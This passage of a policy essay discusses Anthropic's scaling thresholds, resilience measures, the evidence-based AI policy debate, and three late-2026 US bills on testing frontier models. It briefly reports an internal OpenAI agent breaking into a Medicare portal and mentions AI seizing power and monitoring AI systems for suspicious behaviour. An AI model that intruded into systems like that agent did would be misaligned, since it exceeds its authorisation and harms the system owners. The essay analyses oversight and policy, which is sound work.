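The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation. As Zinner points out, Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not discuss, and the filing doesn't identify the models or give a date or the size of the speed-up. A company that wanted to make its technology sound impressive could declare a threshold met too early, or one that wanted to avoid the consequences could declare it too late, and the public could not tell.

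The consequences in this case are modest. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and improve its security and alignment testing. It has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company isn't bound by its past promises either. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee notes that the company has always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

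In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, which counts against the prediction. But such an announcement is easy to make when little follows from it, and a company that had promised to stop work at a factor of 2 would have been under far more pressure to report a figure just below it, such as 1.97.

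A law could avoid some of these problems by having somebody other than the developer judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and by setting the consequences in advance. The law would also have to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has usually added the safeguards in that situation, which is sensible for a filter that costs little. It would be much harder to justify halting a whole industry each time an evaluator couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

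### Defences that work against anyone

A society can also prepare for harm without knowing where it will come from. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued for this in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which calls resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on what AI is able to do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

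Resilience avoids much of the evidence dilemma because most of the measures would be worthwhile even without the risks from AI. Fixing the flaw in Medicare's server would have kept out human hackers as well as OpenAI's agent. Laboratories that check orders for synthetic DNA can stop a terrorist whether or not an AI helped design the virus. Tawil (2026) similarly argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that governments have reason to begin preparing now, whichever forecast of AI's effect on jobs proves right.

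The argument's own premise weakens it, because institutions that adapt slowly will also be slow to build defences. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency recently urged "immediate" action to upgrade encryption standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings. In 2022 the American government gave itself until 2035 to do a comparable job, moving its systems to encryption that quantum computers can't break. An AI can find flaws in minutes that hospitals and water companies take years to fix. Defenders can use AI too, but they have to get the fix installed everywhere, because an attacker needs only one system without it.

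Resilience also works only if people survive to recover. It can reduce the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered disease, which also makes it harder for an AI to seize power, but it offers little protection against a superintelligence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would reply that superintelligence is speculative, while hospitals already run unpatched software. That is a good reason to patch the software first, but not to neglect other precautions.

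### The quarrel over "evidence-based" policy

Bommasani had earlier helped to start an argument about how much evidence AI rules need. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and colleagues said that policy should follow from a scientific understanding of AI's risks, especially marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of search engines and other existing tools. They wanted governments to act while that understanding developed, by paying for research, making companies disclose more, watching for harm after release, and drawing up a plan that matched possible findings with suitable responses.

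In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that good policy needs evidence, but argue that demanding a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks. They note that tobacco companies in about 1965 and fossil fuel companies in about 1985 used similar calls for evidence to delay regulation. Kehoe defended leaded petrol in much the same way. Casper and colleagues therefore want regulators to begin by helping people to identify, study and debate the risks. They propose 15 goals, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could do substantially more to meet them.

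The two papers recommend many of the same things, but they differ on what governments should do before the evidence comes in. Casper and colleagues make the stronger case where a company controls the data, because a company that benefits from ignorance has little reason to end it. But their history of industries abusing the demand for evidence doesn't show that everyone who makes the demand is stalling. Scientists also had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking causes cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

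If a company refuses to share a test result, a regulator could assume the worst about it. Courts do something similar when one party destroys a document, and a judge may let the jury assume that the document would have hurt that party's case. This approach might suit both sides of the AI debate, because a company would gain nothing by hiding a result and nobody would have to presume that every new model is dangerous. It would not help with questions that no company can answer, such as what a superintelligence would want.

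### Who would have to prove what in Congress

Three American proposals from late 2026 differ on this point. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who has to make the case | Status on 5 December 2026 |
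|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer, who needs approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer has to meet federal standards, and the government can also block a model it finds unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
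| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Mainly the government, since there are no binding federal safety standards to meet | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, without the Republican who led the original |

These differences matter most when the evidence is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's biology trial. If an approval system required developers to show a model was safe, an inconclusive trial would keep the model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same result would probably not stop a release, because the government would need some reason to step in.

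Approval before release would not cover systems that companies use only internally, though. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system that the company had not released. The draft SAFE AI Act would cover such systems by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before they sell them. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions the developers did not intend. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to predict each danger.

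The SAFE AI Act's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, make companies limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the resources they put into developing a model. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's speed-up has been hard to measure, which suggests that a limit on growth would be hard to enforce, since officials would have to agree on what counts as growth. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but developers could partly escape it by finding more efficient methods.

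The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes both parties on the burden of proof. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. That is a much lighter burden than proving a model harmless, because a company could show its work and still have gotten some of it wrong.

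None of the three is law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI measures had got through House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so unless it acts within weeks, the sponsors will have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July. The original bill had backers from both parties and would have set uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

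### What both sides could accept

People with very different expectations about AI already agree on some precautions. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), by Kapoor and colleagues, describes views shared by people who wrote the "AI 2027" scenario and researchers who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Both groups accept that alignment is unsolved, so nobody should rely on training alone to keep a model safe. They want to keep AI from running critical systems on its own, make developers disclose more, require independent audits, and improve governments' ability to track what AI can do. They also oppose letting AI build better AI without people monitoring it.

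The support extends well beyond AI researchers. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding federal standards. People who think like Thierer would still resist binding standards set in advance. They might find incident reports easier to accept, since the lawsuits and product recalls they prefer depend on somebody finding out what went wrong.

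Someone who holds the conditional claim would consider all of this too little. Audits and incident reports describe systems too weak to take over, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from them will apply to a superintelligence. A trigger protects people only if somebody stops when it goes off, and Anthropic continued after meeting its threshold. Even embedded evaluators don't slow development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that the company will accept evaluators unilaterally but wants the rest of its plan for a slower pace to apply across the industry.

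The timing also looks bad from this point of view. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not begin until July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The power to limit growth comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but officials could choose not to use it, and it would not apply to laboratories in other countries.

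They would still have reason to support many of these measures. A treaty to prevent superintelligence would need inspectors who know how to examine an AI laboratory, and governments that know who is training which AI systems. Critics who think the treaty is unnecessary should want the same inspectors, because inspectors could find evidence that current methods are safer than MIRI believes.
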